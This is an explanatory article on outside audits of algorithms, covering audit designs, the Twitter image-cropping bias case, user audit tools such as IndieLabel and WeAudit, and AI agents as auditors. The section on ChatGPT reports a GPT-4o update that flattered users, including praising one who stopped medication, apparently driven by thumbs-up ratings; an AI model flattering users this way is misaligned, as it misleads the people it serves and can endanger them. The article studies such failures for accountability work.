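# AI agents and ordinary users as auditors of deployed algorithms

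## What it means to audit an algorithm from outside

An algorithm audit is a systematic test of an algorithmic system for harmful, unfair or undisclosed behavior. The system might rank social media posts, set prices in an online shop or answer questions in a chat window. The auditor gives it inputs, records the outputs and looks for a pattern. One odd result is not enough. *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), the paper by Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues that first classified audit methods, notes that YouTube might recommend a particular video to one person for any number of reasons, and that the recommendation becomes a problem if it is part of a widespread pattern. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) adopts a definition from Birhane and colleagues, under which an audit must also compare the system with stated expectations and aim at accountability.

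In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version for jobs, researchers send employers equally strong résumés, some under the name Emily and some under the name Lakisha, and compare the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed similar audits of online platforms. They expected organized opposition from the companies under test, because a housing audit estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, whereas an audit of Google's search engine examines a single company.

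### Why outsiders test what companies also test

Companies test their own systems too, usually with access that no outsider gets, but a company may want behavior that an outsider would call a fault. Sandvig and colleagues give an example from before the web. American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system through which travel agents booked flights on many airlines. Users tended to choose the first flight on the screen, so the airline adjusted the ranking to favor its own flights, including some that were much longer and more expensive than the alternatives. Travel agents and competitors noticed. An internal audit would presumably have approved the ranking, since the airline's president told Congress that this preference was the reason for building the system. In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board required such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

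Even an honest internal audit has trouble persuading outsiders. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside parties and the public do not see such audits as credible and independent. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) acknowledges that outsiders may regard the work as "marking one's own homework", and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says internal audit teams are not independent enough, even when they have some distance from the people who build the product. Another reason to audit from outside is that a bias may become visible only once the system affects people outside the company, according to the Eticas Foundation's *Adversarial Algorithmic Auditing Guide*, a manual for auditors who work without a company's cooperation.

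Most outsiders can choose what goes into a system and see what comes out, but they cannot see its code, data or internal workings. An audit done with only this access is called a black-box audit. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) describes the typical auditor as an ordinary user who runs a little code to send requests to a platform and collect the answers for analysis.

How much such an audit can establish is disputed. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts black-box access with white-box access to a model's internals and "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the company's own test results. A black-box auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. If a chatbot refuses a question, the auditor cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or a separate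 filter. A company that knows the test questions can correct the answers to those without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also describes this as the weakest form of access to a trained model, but treats it as the minimum for an informative audit because it yields concrete evidence about the system and lets auditors apply one procedure to many systems. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because outputs are good evidence that a harm occurs but poor evidence of its cause inside the model, and even weaker evidence that no other harm exists.

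### Five designs, and the place of AI agents

Sandvig and colleagues distinguished five ways to run an audit, and later researchers have mostly kept their list.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the system's source code | Rules and formulas in the program | What the program does with live data and undisclosed settings |
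| Survey of users | Asks people what they saw in normal use | Problems that real users report | Causes, or anything users forget or misreport |
| Scraping audit | Sends repeated requests and stores the results | What the system returns to a given request, at scale | Why it returns that, or what a user with a long history would get |
| Sock-puppet audit | Runs accounts that pose as users | How results change with one trait or habit | Whether real users, with richer lives online, see the same |
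| Crowdsourced audit | Has many volunteers or paid testers do set tasks or hand over records | What the system gives to real people | What happens to people outside the group; often the cause |

Only the code audit goes beyond black-box access. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that it would work even with full disclosure, since nobody writes an explicit instruction to discriminate and the harm may arise only when the program processes particular data. The social network X, formerly Twitter, has since made a test possible by publishing much of the code that selects posts for its users. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through a repository of roughly 615,000 lines. They reached 13 dead ends, where the running system depends on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. The components that filter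 and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Even with the published code, much of why a feed looks as it does remained unexplained, and black-box methods can show only how it looks.

Scraping is the automated collection of data from web pages or apps, such as using a script to copy every price from a series of pages. In 2014 a journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix addresses one after another and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. The count describes the catalog well but doesn't show which viewers Netflix steers toward which genre. Some companies also offer an API, an interface through which a program can request data or model outputs directly. The company decides what the API supplies. It also sets terms of service, the contract for using its product, which often forbid scraping even pages that anyone can open. American law on scraping and European rules on data access both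 affect what happens after a breach.

In the original scheme, sock-puppet and crowdsourced audits differ only in whether a program or a person operates the account. Sandvig and colleagues thought crowdsourcing was the most promising of the scheme's five audit types, partly because platforms direct their prohibitions at automated use. They had in mind testers who carry out set tasks, such as running the same web search from different countries. The Eticas Foundation also includes people who donate records of their normal use or install a browser extension that collects them. These records are realistic, but it is hard to recruit a representative group, and the records alone are not enough to determine where a bias comes from. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) gave its name to a practice that needs no organizer, in which ordinary users detect and test an algorithm's faults in the course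 of normal use.

Researchers have used some of these designs far more than others. *WEIRD Audits?* (Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak, 2024) reviewed 176 published audits of online platforms. In 87 of them, researchers scraped results without imitating any particular kind of user, and in 48 they did imitate one, which roughly corresponds to the sock-puppet design. In another 32 they used crowdsourcing, and in one they read code.

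An AI agent is a program in which a language model reads its input, chooses an action and carries it out, over many steps. In a sock-puppet audit, the agent replaces the script that controls an artificial account. A scripted account follows rules written in advance, such as watching every video on a list. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) argue that such accounts can be "flat" and predictable. They gave a language model a persona, a description of a user that determines how the account behaves, and let the model decide what to do with each post. The aim is to combine some of the realism of human testers with the control researchers have over artificial accounts, though how lifelike the behavior is remains open to question. An agent can also conduct the conversation when the system being audited is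 itself a language model.

Agents are also useful when every website has a different layout, because a script would have to be rewritten for each one. *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits* (Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand, 2026) tested an agent on the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. The agent was told to follow the steps Californians take to ask to see their data, stop before the final request, and record any manipulative design along the way. It completed 81% of these procedures. On the first 100 sites, the software's own success signal showed 95% completion but a stricter check found 87%, so auditors who use an agent also need to check the agent itself.

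### Why an audit needs a comparison

Suppose an auditor suspects that a video app shows more gambling advertisements to young adults. She opens one account with a stated age of 20 and another with a stated age of 50, and looks at forty advertisements on each. She sees nine gambling advertisements on the 20-year-old's account and four on the 50-year-old's.

With only two accounts, she cannot tell whether age explains the difference. She may have clicked on a poker video with the younger account, or used it on the night of a big football match. She may have used the accounts in two cities, with a bookmaker advertising in only one of them. The app may choose advertisements partly at random, in which case the difference between nine and four could be luck. Or the company may be running an A/B test, in which it randomly shows users different versions of a product and compares the results, and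 the younger account was assigned the version with more gambling advertisements.

She needs many accounts of each age that watch the same videos at the same hour from the same place. Time and place then affect both groups alike, and the versions in any A/B test should be spread across both. She can also compare accounts within each group to see how much the app varies for users who are alike. If two 20-year-olds with identical habits often differ by five advertisements, her original finding was very weak evidence.

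Earlier audits of YouTube had contradicted one another, with some concluding that it pushes viewers toward popular videos and others that it pushes them toward niche and extreme ones. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) examined how such findings depend on the way an audit is done. The researchers ran automated accounts from one location and synchronized them, so that each reached the same point in its chain of recommendations within a few seconds of its counterpart. To reduce the influence of A/B tests, they made at least eight identical runs for each feature they tested. The video from which an account started its chain mattered much more than the videos it had watched beforehand, so two careful teams that chose different starting videos could easily have reached opposite conclusions about the same algorithm.

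Four ideas from statistics come up in almost every audit.

A sample is the set of accounts, people or pages that an auditor observes to draw conclusions about the rest. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a lopsided selection. Of the 176 audits that Urman and colleagues reviewed, 132 focused on English content and none on Hindi content.

A control group is a set of accounts that the auditor leaves unchanged as a baseline. For each persona, Morosini and colleagues kept the original profile on 20 accounts and changed the age, gender or location shown to the platform in three other groups of 20. They used the same instructions for all 80 accounts, so if a group differed from the control group by more than chance would explain, the altered trait was probably the cause.

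A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far off the estimate may be because of chance in the sample. The usual 95% interval is calculated with a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. In the data-broker audit, Sun and colleagues estimated that 55.6% of procedures in their sample of 100 sites had unnecessary barriers, such as a demand for government identification, with an interval from 44.7% to 66.4%. For the other 356 sites, the estimate was 48.6%, with a narrower interval from 42.9% to 54.4%. Confidence intervals don't account for measurement errors, and the audit's agent detected only 40.5% of the cases of hidden information that human reviewers had found.

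An auditor who tests many hypotheses will find some effects by chance, a problem called multiple testing. At the usual 5% significance threshold, twenty tests of effects that do not exist produce one false positive on average. Morosini and colleagues found roughly twice as many significant effects for individual personas as chance alone would predict. This suggests that some of the effects are real, but perhaps half are false positives, and the count does not show which ones. Auditors can guard against this by fixing a short list of hypotheses in advance or by requiring stronger evidence for each one as the list grows.

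## How Twitter users tested its image-cropping tool for racial bias

In 2018 Twitter began using a machine-learning model to decide which part of a large photo to show in the feed. The model, trained on records of eye movements, predicted saliency, meaning how likely people are to look at each part of a picture. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021), a paper by three of the company's researchers, explains how the crop worked. The model scored each point on a grid laid over the picture, and the software trimmed either the width or the height to keep the highest-scoring point in view. If the scores were nearly the same on the left and the right, it cropped to the center. The system did not use face recognition, but when two people stood far apart in a picture, often only one could fit in the preview.

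### From one screenshot to a public experiment

On September 18, 2020, doctoral student Colin Madland posted on Twitter about a fault in the video-call program Zoom, which had failed to detect a Black colleague's head. His screenshot showed both men side by side, but Twitter's cropped preview showed only Madland, who is white. When he flipped the picture so that the men switched places, the preview still showed him.

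The next day the programmer Tony Arcieri posted two very tall pictures. Each had Barack Obama's face at one end and the Republican senator Mitch McConnell's at the other, with a long white gap between them. Obama was at the top of one picture and at the bottom of the other, but Twitter's cropped previews showed McConnell both times.

Other users proposed explanations unrelated to race, which anyone could test by posting another picture. Arcieri's pair had already made position an unlikely cause. To test whether McConnell's red tie attracted the crop, Arcieri swapped the ties, and the crop showed McConnell again. According to Engadget's *Twitter has 'more analysis to do' after algorithm shows possible racial bias*, reversing the order of the photos or the names made no difference either.

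The evidence for the objection about contrast was stronger. Obama appeared in the crop when Arcieri inverted the colors, and when another user, Kim Sherrell, chose a photo in which his smile stood out more. Someone else suggested darkening McConnell's face and lightening Obama's, which would separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of smiles and glasses. People also varied the background and tried cartoon characters and dogs. One user pointed out that no single example could establish a systematic bias.

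Vinay Prabhu, a researcher on algorithmic bias, ran a more systematic test with 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background. The tool cropped to the Black face in 52 pairs and the white face in 40. In VentureBeat's *Apparent racial bias found in Twitter photo algorithm*, Prabhu said he was reconsidering the project because people might cite the ratio as proof that the tool was not racist. The ratio would have been poor proof, because a fair coin tossed 92 times gives a split at least that uneven about one time in four.

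Twitter replied that it had tested the model before launch and found no racial or gender bias, but that it had more analysis to do. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come*, published on October 1, 2020, described the test. Staff had combined two faces in one image, in random order, and recorded which face contained the point the model scored highest. They did this 200 times for each of four comparisons: white with Black, white with Indian, white with Asian, and male with female. The company conceded that it should have published the method at launch and foreseen the potential for harm, and it promised to rely less on automatic cropping.

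Twitter's pre-launch test covered nearly the same question as the users' tests, but its 200 trials left a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way. It would usually have missed a preference of 54 to 46.

### What the larger studies measured

Yee and her two co-authors ran the same kind of test on a much larger scale. They collected photographs of celebrities through Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia, and grouped them as Black women, Black men, white women and white men. For each of the six possible pairings, they drew one photo at random from each group, joined the two side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They repeated this 10,000 times per pairing. They compared the results with demographic parity, under which each group's photo would contain that point half of the time.

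Twitter's summary, *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), reports that the tool favored white faces in 54% of comparisons with Black faces, and women in 58% of comparisons with men. The racial gap was wider among women, where the tool favored white faces 57% of the time, than among men, where it favored them 52% of the time. It favored white women over Black men in 63.5% of comparisons. The stated margin of error is one percentage point, but it covers only random sampling within this collection. The collection had just 213 photos of white women, so the same ones were used repeatedly, and other photos might have given somewhat different figures.

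Users had therefore been right about the direction of the racial bias, but their examples had made it look much stronger than it was. McConnell kept appearing because the software gives the same result whenever it receives the same picture. Swapping the men's positions or ties tested whether those details mattered, but the sample still contained only one Black man and one white man. Some users had also reported crops that favored men over women, but the measured preference was for women.

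Yee and colleagues found some support for the theory about contrast. When they scored each photo alone and compared the scores afterward, the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the gap between white and Black women shrank, so the rest of the picture evidently affected how a face scored. Most of the celebrity photos had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. In Prabhu's test, which used white backgrounds, the tool had slightly preferred Black faces. Yee and colleagues called this explanation speculative and added that contrast would not excuse the disparity.

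The researchers were more certain about a second cause, which they named argmax bias, after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value. Two faces in one picture often have nearly equal scores, but the software always crops around the highest. A tiny difference in score then determines which face is cut from the preview, and everyone who posts that picture gets the same crop.

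*Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, an independent audit by Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, found larger racial gaps. They copied the dimensions of Arcieri's picture and the white gap between its faces. They used portraits of volunteers with neutral expressions and tested 500 random pictures for each pairing.

| Pairing | White face won, Twitter's study | White face won, independent audit |
|---|---|---|
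| White man and Black man | 52% | 59% |
| White woman and Black woman | 57% | 82% |
| White woman and Black man | 63.5% | 90% |

The two studies differed in both the photographs and the layout, so we can't tell from the table which of these widened the gap. The portraits came from the same collection as those in Prabhu's first test, where Black faces had come out slightly ahead, so background contrast is unlikely to be the full explanation. Prabhu and colleagues warned that a small change in lighting, background or proportions could transform the results, and that anyone could exploit this to get the answer they wanted. They also ran Arcieri's original picture through two rival systems. Google's would have shown Obama. Apple's highest-scoring point was on McConnell's red tie, so the tie theory, though wrong about Twitter's system, would have been plausible for Apple's.

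The studies also disagreed about a different complaint, that the tool cropped women's photos to their bodies. Twitter's researchers checked 100 photos of each gender and found at most three per group in which the crop missed the head, usually because of something like a number on a sports jersey. Prabhu and colleagues tested the kind of picture users had complained about, full-length photos of women on red carpets in front of walls covered with logos. The crop centered on the body in 138 of 336 such photos (41%), often because the model was responding to a logo at that height. Both findings can be true because a general sample of celebrity photos contains few pictures of this kind.

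### The end of automatic cropping and the first bias bounty

In March 2021 Twitter began testing a display that showed photos of standard proportions in full. In May it gave all users the new display and an accurate preview before posting. The company concluded that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people". Yee and colleagues argued that equal cropping rates would not have resolved the question of bias, because the meaning of a crop depends on its context. For example, cutting a darker-skinned person out of a photo of two software engineers has a different effect from cutting that person out of a photo of two criminals.

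According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes of Twitter's decision to open up its image cropping* (2021), Yee also regarded the study as "pretty limited in scope" and wanted a formal way for outsiders to submit problems that the team had not thought of. Software companies already had a model for this in bug bounties, in which they pay outsiders who report security flaws. In a bias bounty, a company pays outsiders who show that an algorithm treats people unfairly or harms them in some other way.

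Twitter opened what it billed as the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty on July 30, 2021, and announced the winners just over a week later at the hacker conference DEF CON. Tech Brew (2021) reported that entrants received the cropping code and that the prizes totaled $7,000. The winner generated artificial faces, varied their features and compared the scores the tool gave them. The tool favored slim, young faces with light or warm skin and stereotypically feminine features, according to Platformer's *How Twitter got research right*. The second- and third-place entries showed that it disadvantaged people with white or gray hair and favored English over Arabic script in images. None of the pairings in Twitter's own two tests would have detected bias involving age, weight or script.

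Entrants had the code, so they could run thousands of trials without posting anything. *Everyday algorithm auditing* points out that the contest also required more technical skill than posting a picture did. Contests on generative AI have required less of entrants. At Penn State's "Bias-a-thon," students and faculty submitted more than 80 prompts that had drawn biased or stereotyped output from popular tools.

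A bounty depends on the company wanting to hear the results. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, he disbanded its AI ethics team. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) cites this case as a limit on what users can achieve from outside a company.

### Everyday algorithm auditing

The cropping case is one of four audits by ordinary users that Shen, DeVos, Eslami and Holstein examined closely in *Everyday algorithm auditing*. Participants in such audits may work alone or together, with or without technical training, but they decide for themselves what to test next.

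The paper describes four stages. The first is initiation, when someone runs into a problem, usually by accident, as Madland did while posting about Zoom. The second is awareness raising, when that person tells others, who pass it on. The third is hypothesizing and testing, as with the theory about the tie and the picture with swapped ties. The fourth is remediation, which may mean press coverage, a lawsuit or a change to the product. Real cases can skip stages or go through them in a different order.

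Two of the paper's other cases concern review sites. From about 2011, small-business owners suspected that Yelp hid their good reviews after they declined to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forums, and some customers posted reviews to see whether they would stay visible. Many owners sued and got wide publicity, but they lost, and nobody proved the bias. On Booking.com, guests who gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category found that the site calculated an overall score of 2.5 out of 10. They could not talk to one another on the site, so they wrote warnings in their reviews. The fault was easy to demonstrate but got little attention. Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1.

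### Whether users find what experts miss

*Everyday algorithm auditing* claims that users detect serious problems that formal audits often miss. One reason is that users encounter the software in the contexts where it is actually used. The paper cites a product team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, then learned from users after release that it labeled mosques and synagogues as churches. Another reason is that people whom a system has treated badly know what to look for. A third is that thousands of people will try pictures that a small team would never think of.

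The complaint about women's bodies fits the claim well. Users noticed the crops in red-carpet photos. Twitter's general sample showed almost no such crops, but an audit of the pictures in question found them in two cases out of five. The racial bias is a weaker example, because Twitter had tested for it before launch, though with too few trials. Users pressured the company to test again, but it took professional researchers with a large sample to measure the effect.

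Far more people talked about the cropping tool than tested it. Li, Kingsley and colleagues (2023), in *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits*, collected 11,323 tweets about the tool from 10,160 people. They coded a sample by hand and trained a classifier to label the rest. About 69% of the tweets were mainly emotional reactions, while roughly 10% contained evidence and 6% proposed an explanation. Li and colleagues still see value in the reactions because outrage draws the attention of journalists and companies. Only about one participant in 17 posted more than once. The leading participants were not a cross-section of the public, since seven of the ten who posted most had a research or technical background.

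Outrage also affects which tests people see. A preview that cuts out a former president spreads quickly, while one that shows both faces, or only the Black man's, gives people little reason to post. Readers of the thread could count the failures but not the pictures people had tried without finding anything, so they couldn't work out a failure rate. Input's *Is Twitter's image cropping algorithm racially biased?* reported at the time that some of the more thorough user tests were less conclusive. An organizer can supply the missing total by giving everyone the same task and keeping all the results, as researchers did with the 437 volunteers who compared Instacart's prices. Tools such as WeAudit and IndieLabel also help untrained users test more systematically.

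A single example can prove some faults, however rarely they occur. When Google Photos labeled a programmer's Black friends as gorillas, that one case was enough, because the software should never do that to anyone. *Everyday algorithm auditing* calls this instance-based auditing and contrasts it with comparison-based auditing, where the harm lies in a pattern across many cases. Users are well placed to find faults that a single example can prove. They can also have good reason to suspect a harmful pattern, but they can be wrong about it.

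Complaints that the Apple Card discriminated against women may have been a false alarm. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Others, including Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, reported similar gaps, and within two days New York's financial regulator announced an investigation. About a year and a half later it found no illegal discrimination against women. The journalist Liz O'Sullivan disputed this, arguing that the regulator's method fell far short of current standards for audits, so the question may still be open. The testimonies alone could not have shown whether the card discriminated, since they came from people with a grievance and left out couples who got equal limits.

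The regulator might have moved more slowly for someone less famous. Li and colleagues compare the case with Portrait AI, an app that redrew selfies as 18th-century European paintings. From May 2020, users complained that it turned people of color into white people. No celebrities and few journalists took up the complaint. The app's makers added an apology to its description and promised to fix the problem soon, but users were still reporting it in early 2022. Even on Twitter, the attention a problem received did not match how serious it was. In January 2019, a user noticed a preview that cut off the heads of two women but kept those of two men. Hardly anyone joined in, though that user had about as many followers as the people who later started the case about racial bias.

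### The chatbot that flattered its users

Testing a chatbot is even easier than testing a cropping tool, because any user can ask it anything and post the answer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were sharing screenshots of its extravagant flattery. The chatbot praised plainly bad ideas, and in one widely shared exchange it said it was proud of a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication. Researchers call this tendency to please or agree with the user "sycophancy". OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

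OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) explains that the model had done well on the standard evaluations, but none of the checks that decided whether to release it measured sycophancy. A few expert testers had said that the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the small group of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it, so the company released it. Part of the cause was probably a reward that OpenAI had added in training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

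Users therefore helped both to cause the fault and to expose it. Their individual ratings had helped produce the flattery and get it past the company's checks, because a person who receives a compliment in a private chat may just enjoy it. The fault became obvious once people could read the compliments the chatbot was paying everyone else.

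## WeAudit and IndieLabel, tools that help untrained users run an audit

The people who posted most often about Twitter's cropping tool mostly had research or technical backgrounds. For *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues recruited 23 people aged 20 to 64 through social media, Craigslist and local mailing lists to learn how a broader group looks for bias.

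Each participant first spent about an hour on a video call, searching Google Images and thinking aloud. The researchers had them search for pictures of a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding, because they expected lopsided results. The search for a thug, for example, returned mostly Black men. Participants then made up their own searches. Over the next 14 days, they kept a diary of suspicious results from anywhere online. Finally, in four workshops, groups of three to five tried to turn a diary entry into a report that someone could act on.

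### How people search without a tool

Participants often started from a bias they had encountered in their own lives. A self-described plus-size participant noticed that pictures for "group of people" left out larger bodies. An Indian participant immediately saw that the wedding pictures did not represent weddings in India. One workshop examined a search for disability that had returned mostly canes and wheelchairs. A participant with an autistic child in the family explained how such results could mislead relatives looking for information.

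Fourteen of the 23 also made comparisons, a rough version of a controlled test. One searched for "good neighborhood" and then "bad neighborhood" to see how the pictures differed. Others tried several phrases but couldn't get pictures of nagging men.

Experience could also mislead people. Some participants expected a bias, found little or no evidence of it, and concluded that they had been right. When asked to find a beautiful woman, one participant thought the results represented every race, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. After seeing one or two pictures of a minority, some people concluded that the results were balanced and others that they were biased.

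The diaries produced 160 reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching. Only 77 described a problem that was both harmful and caused by an algorithm, though the researchers had encouraged people to send in doubtful cases. Many reports also lacked facts that other people needed to judge them. A workshop group wanted to know whether YouTube was favoring videos by male game developers, but the report did not give the user's gender, age or search history. Another group could not agree whether some pictures of earrings came from a search or an advertisement.

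### IndieLabel and the opinions it predicts

One screenshot is little evidence of how a system treats a whole subject, and few volunteers will label thousands of examples. Lam, Gordon and colleagues built IndieLabel to address these problems and described it in *End-User Audits* (2022). They tried it on Perspective API, a program that scores how toxic a comment is. According to Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022), publishers such as *The New York Times* use the scores to send comments to a human reviewer or reject them automatically.

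The user first rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The comments cover the full range, with extra ones near the line between toxic and nontoxic, where a small difference of opinion changes the label.

IndieLabel then predicts how this user would rate thousands of other comments. It uses collaborative filtering, the method film services use to guess what a customer will like from the ratings of customers with similar taste. Here the other ratings come from the people who labeled Perspective's training data, and each person's ratings are available separately. Building the personal model takes about 30 seconds.

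Next the user picks a topic, or defines one with a list of words, and gets a chart of where Perspective agrees and disagrees with the predicted ratings. Suppose a gay user considers a reclaimed slur harmless among friends. If the chart shows that Perspective scores many friendly comments containing the slur as toxic, the user has evidence of a pattern rather than a single deletion. The user then reads the comments, selects examples and adds an explanation to produce a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

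Lam and her co-authors tested the tool with 17 people who had no technical training. Working independently, the participants found the same kinds of problems that experts had found in earlier audits of Perspective. They also found less familiar problems: Perspective missed veiled hate and flagged too many comments that used reclaimed slurs or discussed race or sexual assault. The trial was small, but the earlier audits support some of its findings.

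Some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when it was used as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues found similar disagreements when they surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. No single set of scores can satisfy everyone, so a difference between Perspective's score and one user's rating isn't necessarily an error. The developer still has to decide whose judgment the product should follow.

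A more serious objection is that users never expressed most of the opinions in the chart. Twenty ratings cannot cover every subject, so a model predicts the rest, and its predictions depend on who labeled the training data. If few of those people shared the user's background, the model may predict a more common view for the user and hide the disagreement that the audit was supposed to find.

Users can partly guard against the model's errors by rating more comments to improve it and by reading the actual comments before reporting anything. Reading them should catch false alarms, since users will notice when a comment doesn't bother them. It helps less when the model wrongly predicts agreement, because the user then has little reason to open those comments.

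### How WeAudit handles generated images

An image generator gives the user no score to dispute, and the same request can produce a different picture each time. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked with users and the practitioners who would receive their reports to design *WeAudit*, a platform for auditing such systems.

A user enters prompts into the image generator Stable Diffusion and compares the results. For example, they might request pictures of a doctor and of a nurse and look at who appears in each set. They can get ideas about where to look from worked examples and other people's explorations. The user then considers whether the difference could harm anyone and writes a report. Other users discuss the report, and more people verify the finding themselves. The user may go back and try another prompt if the discussion raises a question.

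*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports that users who tried the platform in a trial lasting several weeks uncovered subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Practitioners who read the users' reports considered them actionable and were interested in using them in their regular evaluations. However, the reports were about Stable Diffusion, not the practitioners' own products, so the trial did not test whether practitioners would fix anything.

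Verification can help with the missing evidence that troubled the workshop groups, but it can also work against minorities, because verifiers may dismiss a correct report if most of them don't recognize the insult. Wu and Xian (2024) argue in *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems* that evidence of harm from a single user is valuable even when nobody can reproduce it. Recruiting verifiers from the affected group might help, but *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), on tools designed with educators in Hawaiʻi, notes that designers have paid less attention to the needs of specific communities.

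### What happens when an AI assistant helps

Park and colleagues adapted WeAudit's process and added AI agents. In February 2026 they asked 71 students to find failures in a shopping chatbot, such as unsafe advice, invented product details or disregard for a stated budget. Each student worked for 12 minutes with the agents and 12 minutes without them, and about half used the agents first. One agent suggested questions to ask the chatbot, another pointed out possible failures in its answers, and a third drafted the report. The students chose which questions to send and made the final decisions about the findings.

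The average share of attempts that students judged successful rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them. In total, they counted 11 successes in 248 attempts without help and 51 in 310 with it. Thirty students did better with the agents, six did worse, and the other 35 found nothing with or without them.

The agents may have changed the students' standards as well as their skill. Questions that students wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time when the agents were available, against 4.4% when they were not. Students may have learned from the suggestions, or become more willing to call an answer a failure after an agent had done so. They also rated 43% of assisted attempts as high or critical severity, compared with 14% of unassisted ones. To distinguish between these explanations, Park and colleagues recommend that experts judge the conversations without knowing which were assisted.

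The students did not accept everything the failure-detecting agent flagged. It flagged 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, but students counted only 51 as successes. When it did flag something, though, they nearly always kept its label for the type of failure, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student said that, with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

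The effect on hypotheses was mixed too. Individual students tried a wider variety of approaches with help, but the class as a whole had already covered every type without it. Twenty-four students said the suggestions gave them ideas they might not have had, while six described getting stuck on the suggested approach. These effects matter because the main reason to recruit many users is that they think of different things. The agents and the shopping chatbot also both ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 models, so they may have shared some blind spots.

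In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) used AI to produce suspected cases of bias and asked people which ones mattered. A language model wrote everyday scenarios with two possible actions, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. Agents with personas of different races, genders or political views chose between the actions. The researchers kept 506 scenarios in which the groups' choices differed significantly. Because they searched for such differences and discarded most scenarios that lacked them, the total does not show how common the bias is.

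They then showed pairs of cases to 500 paid participants, who made 8,010 choices about which case more urgently needed review. Participants favored cases with high stakes or broad relevance, and focused less on the size of the gap between groups. Some accepted a bias because it matched their own stereotypes. In one scenario, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look overly fearful, but another thought it was realistic. A majority vote could therefore give low priority to stereotypes that most voters share.

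### What companies do with users' reports

Companies have set up several ways to collect reports. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) mentions Meta's use of Dynabench, a platform where people try to make a model fail, and built-in reporting features at OpenAI and Hugging Face. But collecting reports doesn't commit a company to acting on them. A participant in the study by DeVos and colleagues complained that reports to Facebook and Instagram had no effect. Another wanted to approach a news agency first, because developers might ignore a fault that made them money.

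Park and colleagues showed the students' findings to four practitioners who evaluate AI for e-commerce, and asked what they would need before acting. One started with the most frequent type of failure and another with the most severe, while a third would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. They also wanted to know what the auditors had covered, and whether they could replay a conversation after a fix to check that it worked. One asked whether the chatbot's model was at fault or the product lacked a filter. Users can rarely tell from outside, but they can record their exact inputs and the attempts that found nothing.

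None of these trials showed a report leading to a change in a product. There is better evidence that companies respond to public embarrassment. Twitter retreated from automatic cropping, and Alexander and colleagues cite the makers of facial-analysis software, who improved their systems after an audit publicly named them. Michelle Lam, who led the work on IndieLabel, told Stanford HAI that outside organizations could host audits when a developer refused to act, though they would need a suitable dataset and have to rely on public pressure.

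Lam, Pan and colleagues later announced a public version of the tool with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*. Its users can send reports to the alliance's database of AI flaws, so they no longer have to rely on the developer to receive them, though the developer can still ignore the reports.

### Unpaid work and distress

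Critics can fairly ask why people harmed by a product should help its maker for free, a problem Deng and colleagues discuss as invisible labor. The best argument for user audits makes this problem worse. If people who have experienced racism are the most likely to notice racial bias, as DeVos and colleagues suggest, an organizer has good reason to give them the job of looking at it.

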